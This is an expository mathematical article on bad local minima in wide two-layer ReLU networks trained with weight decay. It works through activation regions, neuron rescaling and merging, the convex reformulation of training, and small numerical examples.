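# Bad local minima in wide two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay

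## The training problem and four meanings of "no bad local minima"

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training searches for weights that bring the function's outputs close to known answers on a set of examples, and the loss is a number that measures how far off the outputs are. The standard method, gradient descent, starts from random weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient of the loss. Each step uses only the slope at the current point, so gradient descent can stop at a bad local minimum, a point that no small step improves even though much better weights exist elsewhere.

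Theorists have often studied this danger in networks with one hidden layer, mostly without the penalty on large weights that practitioners routinely add to the loss. They have shown, with and without the penalty, that a wide hidden layer reduces the danger in several precise senses. These senses sound alike, and papers and textbooks sometimes claim one after proving another.

### The network and its loss

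The data are n points x_1, …, x_n, each a list of d numbers, with labels y_1, …, y_n, each a single number. The hidden layer has m neurons, and m is the width of the network. Neuron i has a vector of input weights w_i, with d entries, and one output weight a_i. Given an input x, it computes the dot product w_i·x and replaces a negative result by zero. This operation, max(0, z), is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). The network adds up the results:

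f(x) = Σ_i a_i max(0, w_i·x)

Networks with constant offsets ("biases") fit the same form once every data point has an extra coordinate equal to 1. A parameter setting, θ for short, consists of all m(d + 1) weights. Its loss is

L(θ) = ½ Σ_k (f(x_k) − y_k)² + (β/2) Σ_i (‖w_i‖² + a_i²)

The first sum measures the error on the data. The second is weight decay, and the positive number β sets its strength. It is called weight decay because a gradient step with step size η multiplies every weight by 1 − ηβ and then adds the correction from the data term. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, point out that shrinking the weights and penalising them in the loss are equivalent for gradient descent but not for newer optimisers such as Adam. Here weight decay always means the penalty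 in the loss.

Much of the theory still holds if we replace the squared error with any convex function ℓ of the predictions. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) uses this general loss, with the same β/2 in front of the penalty. Boursier and colleagues write the loss as (1/n) Σ (f − y)² + λ‖θ‖². Multiplying by n/2 gives the form above with β = nλ, without moving any minima.

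### Why the loss is not convex

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is global, so a convex training loss would have no bad local minima. The training loss is not convex, for two separate reasons.

The kink in the ReLU is one source of bad local minima. ICLR Blogposts' *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Two-Layer ReLU Networks* shows this with a single neuron whose output weight is fixed at 1, no weight decay, and two data points, x = −1 with label 1 and x = 1 with label 0.5. If the input weight w is positive, the neuron outputs 0 at the first point and w at the second, so the squared error is 1 + (w − 0.5)², which has a minimum of 1 at w = 0.5. If w is negative, the error is (−w − 1)² + 0.25, which has a minimum of 0.25 at w = −1. The two minima are separated by w = 0, where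 both outputs are 0 and the error is 1.25. Gradient descent with small steps from a positive w therefore converges to w = 0.5, where the error is four times the lowest possible.

The loss also contains the product of a_i and w_i, which makes it non-convex even where the ReLU acts as the identity. Take one data point, x = 1 with label 1, and one neuron with w > 0, so the error is (1 − aw)². The settings (w, a) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) both fit the point exactly. Halfway between them, at (1.25, 1.25), the output is about 1.56 and the error about 0.32, whereas a convex function could not be higher there than at both ends. This second kind of non-convexity is milder, because the error is convex in the single variable p = aw, and a version of that substitution still works with weight decay.

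### Activation regions and a two-point example

Kinks can occur only where w·x_k = 0 for some neuron with input weights w and some data point x_k. For one neuron, this plane divides the space of input weights in two. On one side the neuron is active on x_k and outputs w·x_k, and on the other it outputs zero. The planes for all n data points cut the space into finitely many cones. A neuron pattern is the list of data points on which the neuron is active, together with the sign of its output weight. An activation region is the set of all parameter settings that give each neuron a specified pattern.

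At each data point, each ReLU is either the identity throughout a region or zero throughout it. The predictions are therefore linear in either the input weights or the output weights when the other set is fixed. They are not linear in both together, because the output weights multiply the input weights. The closure of a region also includes its boundary, where some w_i·x_k or some a_i equals zero, including settings where some neurons have all their input and output weights equal to zero.

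Not every list of active points can occur. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) gives the number of possible lists for data in general position. For example, with three such points in the plane, a neuron can have only six of the eight conceivable lists.

The running example from here on has two points on a line, x = −1 with label 1 and x = 1 with label 2, and weight decay β = 0.1. The inputs are the same as in the one-neuron example above, but the second label is larger and both layers now train. A neuron with w above zero is active only on the second point, and a neuron with w below zero only on the first. Counting the sign of the output weight, a neuron has four possible patterns, so a network of width m has 4^m activation regions. Both labels are positive, so a good network needs a neuron with positive output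 weight on each side of zero. If all neurons lie on one side, the network outputs zero at one of the two points and cannot fit both. ICLR Blogposts describes three places where gradient descent on a two-neuron network can end for data of this kind: one neuron on each side, which is the best outcome, both on the left, or both on the right.

### Minima, saddles and regional minima

A global minimum is a parameter setting with the lowest loss that any network of the same width can reach. A local minimum is a setting with a neighbourhood in which no other setting has lower loss. It is strict if every other setting nearby has higher loss, and flat if other settings arbitrarily close to it have equal loss. A local minimum is bad if it is not global; much of the literature calls such minima "spurious" or "sub-optimal". *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann,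 Grillo and colleagues, 2026) still uses nearly the same definitions.

At a stationary point, the slope gives gradient descent no direction to move in. Inside an activation region, this means the gradient is zero. On a boundary, where the gradient jumps, the usual substitute is Clarke stationarity, which requires some weighted average of the gradients in the adjoining regions to be zero. A saddle is a stationary point where arbitrarily small steps can still lower the loss. At most saddles the loss curves downward in some direction, but at a non-strict saddle it does not, so the escape is slow or hard to find.

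A regional minimum, which is less common in textbooks, is a point with the lowest loss in the closure of one activation region, even if a step outside the region would lower the loss. (For this loss, a point that no small step within the closure improves is automatically best in the whole closure, because the problem within each region can be rewritten as a convex one.) Every local minimum is a regional minimum of each region whose closure contains it, because if no small step improves it, no small step within the closure does either. But a regional minimum need not be a local minimum. In the two-point example with two neurons, suppose one neuron is on the right at its best size and the other is zero. This setting has the lowest loss among those with both neurons on the right. But the loss falls if the zero neuron grows to the left, where it starts to fit the point that the first neuron misses,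 so the setting is a saddle in the full space.

### Four claims

In its strongest sense, "no bad local minima" means that every local minimum is global. Deep networks without any ReLU or other non-linearity have this property under mild conditions, according to the survey *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2020). Networks with non-linear neurons often lack it, and extra width does not always restore it. Zimmermann and colleagues construct a target function, itself a ReLU network with three neurons on two-dimensional inputs, for which a bad local minimum persists at every width from three upwards. The minimum is strict at width three and flat at larger widths. Their loss averages over Gaussian inputs and has no weight decay, so the example does not settle the case studied here.

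The next claim in order of strength is that every point has a descent path, meaning a continuous path of parameters that starts at that point, never increases the loss, and ends at a global minimum. Researchers often call this "no spurious valleys", where a spurious valley is a connected component of the set {θ : L(θ) ≤ c}, for some level c, that contains no global minimum. With weight decay, if there are no bad local minima then descent paths exist, essentially because the penalty keeps a descending path from running off to infinity, so it can stop only at a global minimum.

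A point can be a bad local minimum even if a descent path leads from it to a global minimum. Sun and colleagues give a toy example with the loss (1 − vφ(w))² of a single neuron, where φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8 is an unusual activation. At v = 1, w = 1, the output is 0 and the loss is 1. Any small step keeps v positive, so the output stays zero or negative and the loss stays at 1 or above. This makes the point a bad local minimum, since other weights reach loss 0. But when w = 1, the loss is 1 for every v, so one can move v from 1 to −1 without changing the loss and then increase w to about 3.83, which lowers the loss to 0.

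A still weaker claim is that no *strict* bad local minimum exists. It follows from the existence of descent paths, since every path that leaves a strict minimum has to climb first. The converse fails because a flat stretch can have higher loss all around it. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two functions of one variable, both level between −3 and −1. The first decreases from one end of the level stretch, while the second rises on both sides. Neither has a strict minimum on the level stretch, but descent with a little noise would leave the stretch in the first function and could stay there permanently in the second. Li and colleagues call the second kind of stretch a basin, a minimum that is strict as a set, and rule out basins separately.

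The remaining claim is that most activation regions have a global minimum in their closure and no bad regional minimum. Karhadkar and colleagues introduced region counting for networks without weight decay. There are infinitely many local minima, so "most local minima are global" has no obvious meaning, but the number of regions is finite for a given data set and width. Boursier and colleagues extended this approach to networks with weight decay, allowing a fraction ε of the regions to be exceptions.

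This claim can't be ranked against the others. Within a good region, it is stronger than the strongest of them, since it rules out even regional minima from which a step across the boundary would lower the loss. But it guarantees nothing about the exceptional regions, one of which may contain a strict bad minimum with high walls. It also counts every region equally, regardless of size, so "most regions" need not mean most of the parameter space.

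Experts have confused these claims for decades. Sun and colleagues trace one case to a classical theorem about networks with a smooth, S-shaped activation, the sigmoid, and at least as many hidden neurons as data points. The theorem asserted that every local minimum is global. Its proof showed something else, that from any point a tiny nudge leads to the start of a strictly decreasing path to a global minimum. The toy function above has this property as well as bad local minima, so the inference fails. The theorem itself is also false. Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, constructed bad local minima for networks of any width and depth with almost any analytic activation. (The ReLU, because of its kink, is not analytic.)

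Some texts still use looser wording. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) introduces a proposition as showing that spurious local minima do not exist, but the proposition establishes the absence of spurious valleys. Wang and colleagues also summarize their result for the weight-decay loss as "no spurious local minima". They formally define a network as spurious when no descent path leads from it to a global minimum, so they prove the descent-path claim, which allows flat bad minima.

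### From the landscape to gradient descent

All four claims are about the loss function and don't specify a starting point, step size or algorithm, so none of them alone determines where training ends. The gradient is zero at a flat bad minimum, so gradient descent stops there even if a path of constant loss leads to lower loss. Boursier and colleagues give this as the reason ordinary training can get trapped despite descent paths.

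Even the strongest claim allows paths to infinity along which the loss keeps falling towards a value above the best possible one. Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, list the absence of such paths as a separate sense in which a landscape can be "benign". Weight decay rules them out by itself, since the loss is at least (β/2)‖θ‖² and so grows without limit in every direction. It does not rule out saddles, which the strongest claim also allows.

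*When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) shows that gradient descent can stall at a saddle even when there are no bad local minima. The paper studies two ReLU neurons, with output weights of opposite signs, trained without weight decay to fit a linear function u·x on Gaussian inputs. Every stationary point is either a global optimum or a non-strict saddle. Gradient descent reached a global optimum when started near the origin, but stalled at a saddle when the input weights started near 1.5u. At that saddle, both neurons are on one side, as in the two-point example. They point along u, so the network is correct only on the half of the inputs where u·x is above zero.

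A saddle can also delay training without determining where it ends. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) train two neurons to learn a target made of two ReLU neurons at an angle of at most 90 degrees. They prove that every stationary point with both neurons non-zero is a global minimum or a saddle with a downward-curving direction. When the weights start small, both neurons first turn towards the line midway between the two target directions and approach a saddle there. They then separate, and from typical starting points each comes to match one of the target neurons.

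## Rescaling, merging and permuting neurons

Two networks with different weights can make the same predictions on the data, in which case their losses can differ only in the weight decay penalty. Rescaling a neuron or merging two neurons keeps the predictions the same and often lowers this penalty. If small steps of this kind lower the loss, the network is not at a local minimum. Permuting the neurons never changes the loss, but it can move a network from one activation region to another.

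### Rescaling a neuron

Divide a neuron's input weights by a positive number c and multiply its output weight by c. Since max(0, z/c) = max(0, z)/c, the neuron's contribution to the network stays the same for every input x:

ca · max(0, (w/c)·x) = a · max(0, w·x)

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists this rescaling among the standard symmetries of neural networks. The symmetry exists whenever scaling the activation's input by a positive number scales its output by a fixed power of that number, as with the ReLU. Rescaling also preserves the signs of w·x_k and of a, so the neuron keeps its pattern and the network stays in its activation region.

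The penalty does change. Without the factor β/2, the rescaled neuron contributes

‖w‖²/c² + c²a² = (‖w‖/c − c|a|)² + 2‖w‖|a|

Only the square depends on c, and it vanishes at c² = ‖w‖/|a|. At that value the neuron is balanced, since the norm of its input weights and the absolute value of its output weight both equal √(‖w‖|a|). Its contribution is then 2‖w‖|a|. For example, a neuron with one-dimensional input, w = 4 and a = 1 contributes 17. The balanced version, with w = 2 and a = 2, computes the same function and contributes 8.

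The left-hand side is strictly convex as a function of c², so it decreases as c moves from 1 towards the value that minimises it. An unbalanced neuron with w and a both non-zero therefore cannot belong to a local minimum. If only one of them is zero, the neuron outputs zero, and shrinking the other lowers the penalty. So every local minimum consists of balanced neurons, some of which may be zero. These moves stay within the closure of the activation region, so the same is true of every regional minimum.

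The weight decay penalty on a balanced neuron is β‖w‖|a|, which is β times the length of its product vector p = |a|w. The neuron's output at x is max(0, p·x) times the sign of a. The product vector and the sign of a therefore determine the neuron's output and penalty, and also its weights, since w = p/√‖p‖ and a = ±√‖p‖. The next section uses product vectors to rewrite the training problem within a region as a convex problem.

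### Merging two neurons

Two balanced neurons with the same pattern and product vectors p₁ and p₂ can be merged without changing the predictions on the data. We replace the first with a balanced neuron whose product vector is p₁ + p₂ and whose output weight has the same sign as theirs, and set the second to zero. At a data point x_k where both old neurons were active, p₁·x_k and p₂·x_k are positive, so their sum is positive and the new neuron outputs exactly what the old ones did together. Where both were inactive, neither dot product is positive, so neither is their sum, and the output is zero before and after.

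Merging the two neurons changes the penalty from β(‖p₁‖ + ‖p₂‖) to β‖p₁ + p₂‖. By the triangle inequality, the merged penalty is smaller unless p₁ and p₂ point in the same direction, in which case the penalties are equal. A second neuron with the same pattern therefore never lowers the loss below what one neuron can reach. ICLR Blogposts describe this fact as central to the convex reformulation.

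Suppose the data points are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and β = 0.1. Two neurons have input weights (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), and both have output weight 1. Both are balanced, since each input weight vector has length 1, and both are active on all three points. Their joint predictions are 1.24, 1.24 and 2.48, and their weight decay penalty is 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 0.2. The merged product vector is (1.24, 1.24), with length about 1.754, which corresponds to a neuron with input weights of about (0.936, 0.936) and output weight of about 1.324. This neuron makes the same three predictions with a penalty of about 0.175.

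Unlike rescaling, merging can change the network's output on inputs outside the training data. At the input (−1, 1), the original pair of neurons outputs 0.68, all of it from the second neuron, while the merged neuron outputs 0.

Two neurons can be merged only if their output weights have the same sign. If the second neuron above had output weight −1, the predictions would be 0.68, −0.68 and 0. The difference of the product vectors is (0.68, −0.68), and a single neuron with that vector outputs 0.68, 0 and 0, because it is inactive at (0, 1). Merging neurons that are active on different points fails similarly. In the two-point example from the previous section, the left and right neurons have product vectors of opposite sign, which would partly cancel.

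Replacing two neurons with one is a jump, and a local minimum only has to withstand small steps. But one can also merge gradually, moving both product vectors towards their average:

p₁(t) = (1 − t)p₁ + t(p₁ + p₂)/2
p₂(t) = (1 − t)p₂ + t(p₁ + p₂)/2

The sum p₁(t) + p₂(t) stays at p₁ + p₂ and both neurons keep their pattern, so the predictions do not change as t goes from 0 to 1. The total length ‖p₁(t)‖ + ‖p₂(t)‖ is a convex function of t that ends at ‖p₁ + p₂‖. If p₁ and p₂ point in different directions, the total length ends lower than it began, so by convexity it decreases from the start. Therefore, at a local minimum, all non-zero neurons with the same pattern point in the same direction. The move also stays within the closure of the region, so the same holds at regional minima.

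### Splitting a neuron

Merging neurons that already point the same way changes neither the network's output nor the penalty, so a neuron can also be split without changing either. Wang and colleagues split a neuron (w, a) into k neurons (√γ_j w, √γ_j a), where the coefficients γ_j are non-negative and sum to one. Each piece has the product vector γ_j p, so the pieces add up to the original neuron, and their penalties add up to the original penalty.

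The square roots matter only because of weight decay. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar et al., 2026) studies networks without a penalty and uses two simpler ways of splitting a neuron. One copies the input weights and divides the output weight between the copies, and the other divides the input weights and copies the output weight. Both leave the function unchanged. But splitting a balanced neuron evenly in two by either method leaves both halves unbalanced and raises their total penalty by a quarter. Rescaling the halves until they balance gives the square-root version and removes this increase.

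Splitting turns isolated minima into continuous families. Wang and colleagues show this with the same three data points as above, labels 1, 0 and 0, and β = 0.1. The best network has a single non-zero neuron, with positive output weight and product vector of about (0.86, −0.79). The global minima at width five are therefore all the ways of splitting this neuron into at most five pieces. In both of their gradient descent runs on a five-neuron network, the product vectors ended on the segment between the origin and (0.86, −0.79), so both networks were optimal.

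Wang and colleagues also prove that if the merged network is a local minimum, so is every split version of it. The converse fails. In the two-point example, suppose there are two neurons on the right, each with product vector 0.95. Neither can reach the left side by a small step, and their total of 1.9 is optimal for the right-hand point, so this is a bad local minimum, with loss 0.695 compared with 0.29 at the global minimum. Merging them at constant loss gives a network with one neuron of product vector 1.9 and one zero neuron, and this network is the saddle described in the previous section.

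### Permuting the neurons

The network adds up the outputs of its neurons, so their order doesn't affect the predictions or the weight decay penalty. If all m neurons are different, reordering them gives m! parameter settings with the same loss, or 3,628,800 at width ten. There are fewer if some neurons are identical, for instance if several are zero.

If two neurons have different patterns, swapping them takes the network to another activation region. At width two, the two-point example has only two global minima. In one, the left neuron comes first, with product vector −0.9, and the right neuron second, with product vector 1.9. The other has them in the opposite order. These minima lie in two of the 16 regions, and the closures of the other 14 contain no global minimum. The argument for wide networks relies on reordering neurons to fit a given region.

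At width two, no path of constant loss joins the two minima, but a spare neuron makes such paths possible. A neuron can move into the place of a zero neuron by splitting into two copies, one scaled by √(1 − t) and the other by √t, and the loss stays constant as t goes from 0 to 1. At width three, the two-point example has six global minima with one zero neuron, one for each ordering of left, right and zero. From each of them, either the left or the right neuron can move into the empty place. These moves connect the six minima in a single closed loop, and every point on the loop is a global minimum.

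Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for smooth activations without weight decay. If the narrowest network that can reach zero loss has width r and does so only at r! isolated points, all permutations of one another, then adding one neuron joins these points into a single connected set. When r is 2, the set has 12 flat pieces, six with a spare neuron whose output weight is zero and six with a duplicated neuron. These pieces correspond to the corners and sides of the loop above, but extend to infinity because large weights are not penalized. Kim and colleagues point out that with weight decay the optimum need not be unique up to permutation, so one spare neuron is not always enough to connect all global minima.

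### Stationary points are "nearly minimal"

Balance and alignment hold at all stationary points, not only at minima. Wang and colleagues call a network *nearly minimal* if all its neurons are balanced and any two non-zero neurons with the same pattern point in the same direction. They call it *minimal* if it also has at most one non-zero neuron per pattern. They prove that, at any width, every Clarke stationary point of the loss with weight decay (a point where some weighted average of the limits of nearby gradients is zero) is nearly minimal.

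Suppose first that no data point lies on the boundary of any non-zero neuron, so that the loss has an ordinary gradient. Let r_k = f(x_k) − y_k be the error at point k (for another differentiable loss, the derivative of ℓ with respect to that prediction). For a neuron (w, a), let g be the sum of r_k x_k over the data points where it is active. The derivatives with respect to a and w are both zero at a stationary point:

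w·g + βa = 0
ag + βw = 0

If we multiply the first equation by a, take the dot product of the second with w, and subtract, the terms with g cancel. This leaves β(‖w‖² − a²) = 0, so the neuron is balanced.

For alignment, Wang and colleagues use the gradual merging above. Let φ be the angle between two product vectors with the same pattern. Differentiating their lengths at t = 0 gives the slope of the loss along the path:

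−(β/2)(1 − cos φ)(‖p₁‖ + ‖p₂‖)

The slope is negative unless φ is zero. At a stationary point the slope is zero in every direction, so φ must be zero. In the numerical example, cos φ is about 0.54 and the slope is about −0.046.

The second gradient equation gives the same result more directly, along with the direction. It can be written as w = −(a/β)g, where g depends only on the errors and the points where the neuron is active, so neurons with the same pattern are all multiples of the same vector. Two non-zero neurons active on the same points cannot have output weights of opposite sign, because they would then point in opposite directions and could not be active on the same points. A neuron active on no data point has g = 0, so it must be zero.

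If some data points lie exactly on a neuron's boundary, the proof applies the same path to the nearby differentiable networks from the definition of Clarke stationarity. These networks may differ in whether the neuron is active at a boundary point x_k, but w·x_k tends to zero as they approach the original network, so this does not affect the slope in the limit. So all the limiting gradients give the same negative slope along the path, and no weighted average of them can be zero. For this step, two neurons count as having the same pattern only if they also have the same data points on their boundary.

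The two operations also lead to a nearly minimal network from any other starting point. Wang and colleagues construct a continuous path that first balances every neuron and then aligns those with the same pattern, and the loss decreases throughout. Kim and colleagues add that, for a given data set and β, the input weights of non-zero neurons can have only finitely many directions across all stationary points.

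### What fails without weight decay

When β = 0, all three operations still preserve the predictions, but rescaling and merging no longer lower the loss. The equation β(‖w‖² − a²) = 0 becomes 0 = 0, and the condition ag + βw = 0 becomes ag = 0, which does not constrain the direction of w. In the three-point example with labels 1.24, 1.24 and 2.48, the original pair of neurons fits the labels exactly, so without weight decay the pair and all its rescaled copies are global minima, although the two neurons have the same pattern and point in different directions. With any positive β, the original pair is not stationary.

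The set of global minima is therefore far larger without weight decay. According to Boursier and colleagues, this is why adding the penalty makes the landscape harder to optimize, although people often expect it to make a loss more convex. Few of the many networks that fit the data exactly have the smallest norm.

Weight decay also makes neurons more balanced during training. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the gradient of the error term has no effect on the difference a² − ‖w‖², because rescaling does not change the error. The penalty makes this difference shrink in proportion to e^(−2βt), as *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives. At β = 0.1 the difference halves every 3.5 units of time, and at β = 0 it never changes.

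Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, show that the constancy of a² − ‖w‖² can make a global minimum unreachable. If a neuron starts with |a| larger than ‖w‖, then a² always exceeds ‖w‖² by the same positive amount. The output weight a therefore never reaches zero and keeps its initial sign, even if fitting the data requires the opposite one. With weight decay the gap shrinks but stays positive at every finite time, so the sign still cannot change.

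Alignment can take much longer than fitting the data. Xu and colleagues trained 200 neurons with weight decay on four data points, starting from large weights. After 447 passes through the data, the network had fitted the points, but its neurons still pointed in scattered directions. By 80,000 passes, the directions of the neurons that were still active had gathered into two tight groups.

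## One activation region as a convex problem, and the n+1 neurons an optimum needs

Inside a single activation region, the training problem is convex when written in terms of the network's product vectors instead of its weights. A larger convex problem, with one vector for every neuron pattern, has the same optimum as the training problem of any sufficiently wide network.

### The problem inside one region

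Fix an activation region. For neuron i, let S_i be the list of data points on which it is active, and let s_i be the sign of its output weight, +1 or −1. Write v_i = |a_i| w_i for its product vector, which the previous section called p. At a data point in S_i, the neuron contributes a_i w_i·x_k = s_i v_i·x_k to the network's output, and elsewhere it contributes zero. The prediction at x_k is therefore

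ŷ_k = Σ_i s_i v_i·x_k, summed over the neurons active at x_k

This is linear in all the product vectors together, although it is not linear in the weights.

The weight decay penalty of neuron i is at least β‖v_i‖, with equality exactly when the neuron is balanced. The pattern becomes a set of linear inequalities: v_i·x_k ≥ 0 for the points in S_i, and v_i·x_k ≤ 0 for the others. So the regional problem is

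minimise ½ Σ_k (ŷ_k − y_k)² + β Σ_i ‖v_i‖, subject to these inequalities

The squared error of a linear function is convex, the length of a vector is convex, and linear inequalities define a convex set, so the whole problem is convex.

Any parameter setting in the closure of the region gives product vectors that satisfy the inequalities, at a cost no higher than its loss. Conversely, any vectors that satisfy the inequalities give weights

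w_i = v_i/√‖v_i‖, a_i = s_i √‖v_i‖

with both equal to zero if v_i is zero. These neurons are balanced, so the loss of the network equals the cost of the vectors. The lowest loss in the closure is therefore the minimum of the convex problem.

Convexity also explains why any local minimum within the closure has the lowest loss in the whole closure. Suppose a setting of the weights has a loss above that lowest value. If one of its neurons is unbalanced, a slight rescaling lowers the loss. If all are balanced, moving their product vectors in a straight line towards the best ones lowers the convex objective from the start. The formula for the weights turns this line into a continuous path that begins at the original setting and stays in the closure, so small steps along the path lower the loss.

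Wang and colleagues plot the two versions of the problem for one neuron and one data point, x = 1 with label 1. They set β = 1 and omit the factor ½ on the squared error. Along the line w = a = t, with t positive, the loss is 1 − t² + t⁴, which curves downward near t = 0. In terms of v = t², the loss is 1 − v + v², a parabola with its minimum of 0.75 at v = ½, where w = a ≈ 0.71.

### One vector for every pattern

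One could find the global minimum by solving the regional problem in every activation region and keeping the best result, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the width. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) replaces this search with one convex program whose size does not depend on the width.

Let P be the number of different lists of active points that a neuron can have on the given data. Counting the sign of the output weight, there are 2P neuron patterns. Pattern j has a list S_j, a sign s_j and a single vector v_j. The program is

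minimise ½ Σ_k (ŷ_k − y_k)² + β Σ_j ‖v_j‖

where ŷ_k is the sum of s_j v_j·x_k over the patterns active at x_k, and each v_j satisfies the inequalities of its own pattern. This is the regional problem of a network with exactly one neuron of every pattern. It has 2Pd unknowns and 2Pn inequalities.

Its minimum equals the lowest loss that a network of any width can reach. Pilanci and Ergen proved this with convex duality. In *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*, Zeger and Pilanci mention another, two-step proof that merges neurons.

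First, no network has a lower loss than the program's minimum. For any network, we can add up the product vectors of all neurons with the same pattern, assigning a neuron on a boundary to any one of the patterns it fits. Each sum satisfies the inequalities of its pattern because every vector in it does. As when two neurons merge, the predictions stay the same and the penalty cannot rise, so the program's objective value at these sums is at most the network's loss.

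Second, some network has a loss equal to the minimum of the program. We get one by turning each non-zero vector in an optimal solution into one balanced neuron, using the formula for the weights above. A wider network has the same loss if its extra neurons are set to zero.

A network is therefore wide enough if it has as many neurons as some optimal solution has non-zero vectors, so it does not need a neuron for every pattern. The proof does not depend on the squared error. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) states the program for any convex loss and for other activations made of two straight pieces, such as the absolute value.

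The penalty Σ_j ‖v_j‖ is the one used in the group lasso, a method for selecting groups of variables. The length of a vector has a kink at zero, so a vector moves away from zero only if doing so reduces the data error at a rate greater than β. As a result, most of the vectors are usually exactly zero at the optimum.

For data of fixed dimension, solving the convex program takes time polynomial in n, but the time grows exponentially with the dimension. ICLR Blogposts conclude that this method can hardly compete with gradient descent on a GPU in most deep learning settings. For studying bad minima, the program is useful mainly because it gives the global minimum exactly.

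### The two-point example solved

The two-point example has x = −1 with label 1, x = 1 with label 2, and β = 0.1. A neuron can be active on the left point or the right point, with a positive or negative output weight, so the program has four unknown numbers. Write l₊, l₋, r₊ and r₋ for their absolute values. The cost is

½(l₊ − l₋ − 1)² + ½(r₊ − r₋ − 2)² + 0.1(l₊ + l₋ + r₊ + r₋)

The left and right terms share no unknowns, so we can solve each side separately. If l₊ and l₋ are both positive, shrinking them by the same amount keeps the prediction the same and lowers the penalty, so one of them must be zero at an optimum. Since the label is positive, it is l₋. For the same reason, r₋ is zero.

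On the right, ½(r₊ − 2)² + 0.1r₊ has its minimum at r₊ = 1.9, where its value is 0.005 + 0.19 = 0.195. On the left, the minimum is at l₊ = 0.9, where the value is 0.005 + 0.09 = 0.095. The global minimum of the loss is the sum, 0.29. Weight decay leaves each prediction 0.1 short of its label. The right neuron has w = a ≈ 1.38, and the left neuron has w ≈ −0.95 and a ≈ 0.95.

If a side has no neuron with positive output weight, the best prediction there is zero, and the network pays half the squared label: 0.5 on the left or 2 on the right. At width two, this sorts the 16 activation regions into four groups:

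| Sides with a positive-output neuron | Prediction at −1 | Prediction at 1 | Lowest loss in the region | Number of regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.29 | 2 |
| right only | 0 | 1.9 | 0.695 | 5 |
| left only | 0.9 | 0 | 2.095 | 5 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 4 |

The four losses are the same at larger widths, since extra neurons with the same pattern never help.

Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, derive a general formula for one-dimensional inputs without a bias. On each side of zero, the total length of the product vectors at the optimum is

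max(|Σ x_k y_k| − β, 0) / Σ x_k²

where both sums run over the data points on that side. For the example this gives 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 on the right and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 on the left. With stronger weight decay the neurons disappear one at a time. The left neuron is zero from β = 1 upwards, and from β = 2 the best network is the zero network.

The formula is this simple because the pattern inequalities don't matter on a line, where neurons with positive and negative output weights can together produce any prediction on their side. In higher dimensions, one cannot drop the inequalities.

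### A lower bound from the errors

Pilanci and Ergen's duality proof also yields a test of whether a network is globally optimal. Choose one number z_k for each data point, such that every vector u of length 1 satisfies

|Σ_k z_k max(0, u·x_k)| ≤ β

Then every network of every width has a loss of at least Σ_k z_k y_k − ½ Σ_k z_k².

The proof starts from ½(y_k − ŷ_k − z_k)² ≥ 0, which implies that the error term ½(ŷ_k − y_k)² is at least z_k(y_k − ŷ_k) − ½z_k². Summed over the data, the error is therefore at least the claimed bound minus Σ_k z_k ŷ_k. The condition on z, applied to the direction of each neuron's input weights, shows that Σ_k z_k ŷ_k is at most β Σ_i |a_i|‖w_i‖. The weight decay penalty is at least this large, so the error plus the penalty is at least the claimed bound.

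Pilanci and Ergen proved that the best choice of z makes the bound equal to the lowest possible loss. The best z_k are an optimal network's errors, y_k − ŷ_k. In the two-point example both errors are 0.1. The only unit vectors on a line are 1 and −1, and for each the sum in the condition is 0.1, which equals β. The bound is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.01 = 0.29, so no network of any width has a lower loss.

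At an optimum, every non-zero neuron satisfies this condition with equality. In terms of z, the stationarity condition w·g + βa = 0 from the previous section is Σ_k z_k max(0, w·x_k) = βa. Dividing both sides by ‖w‖ = |a| gives Σ_k z_k max(0, u·x_k) = β sign(a), where u = w/‖w‖. So no neuron in an optimal network can have a direction u for which this sum is strictly between −β and β.

### The three-point example

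The three-point example from the previous section has labels 1, 0 and 0 on the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It has six possible lists of active points and therefore 12 patterns, so the program has 24 unknowns. The only non-zero vector at the optimum, about (0.86, −0.79), belongs to the pattern that is active on (1, 0) and (1, 1) but not on (0, 1).

The corresponding network predicts about 0.859, 0 and 0.068. Its loss is 0.129, of which 0.012 is squared error and 0.117 is weight decay. A vector of (1, −1) would fit all three labels exactly, but its penalty alone would be 0.141.

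The errors z_k are about 0.141, 0 and −0.068. The maximum of |Σ_k z_k max(0, u·x_k)| over unit vectors u is therefore 0.1, reached only in the direction of (0.86, −0.79). Every non-zero neuron in an optimal network must point in this direction, so the solution is unique up to splitting and permuting neurons. Wang and colleagues' two five-neuron gradient descent runs both ended at split versions of this neuron, which agrees with the calculation, but two runs on three data points are too few to show how often gradient descent succeeds.

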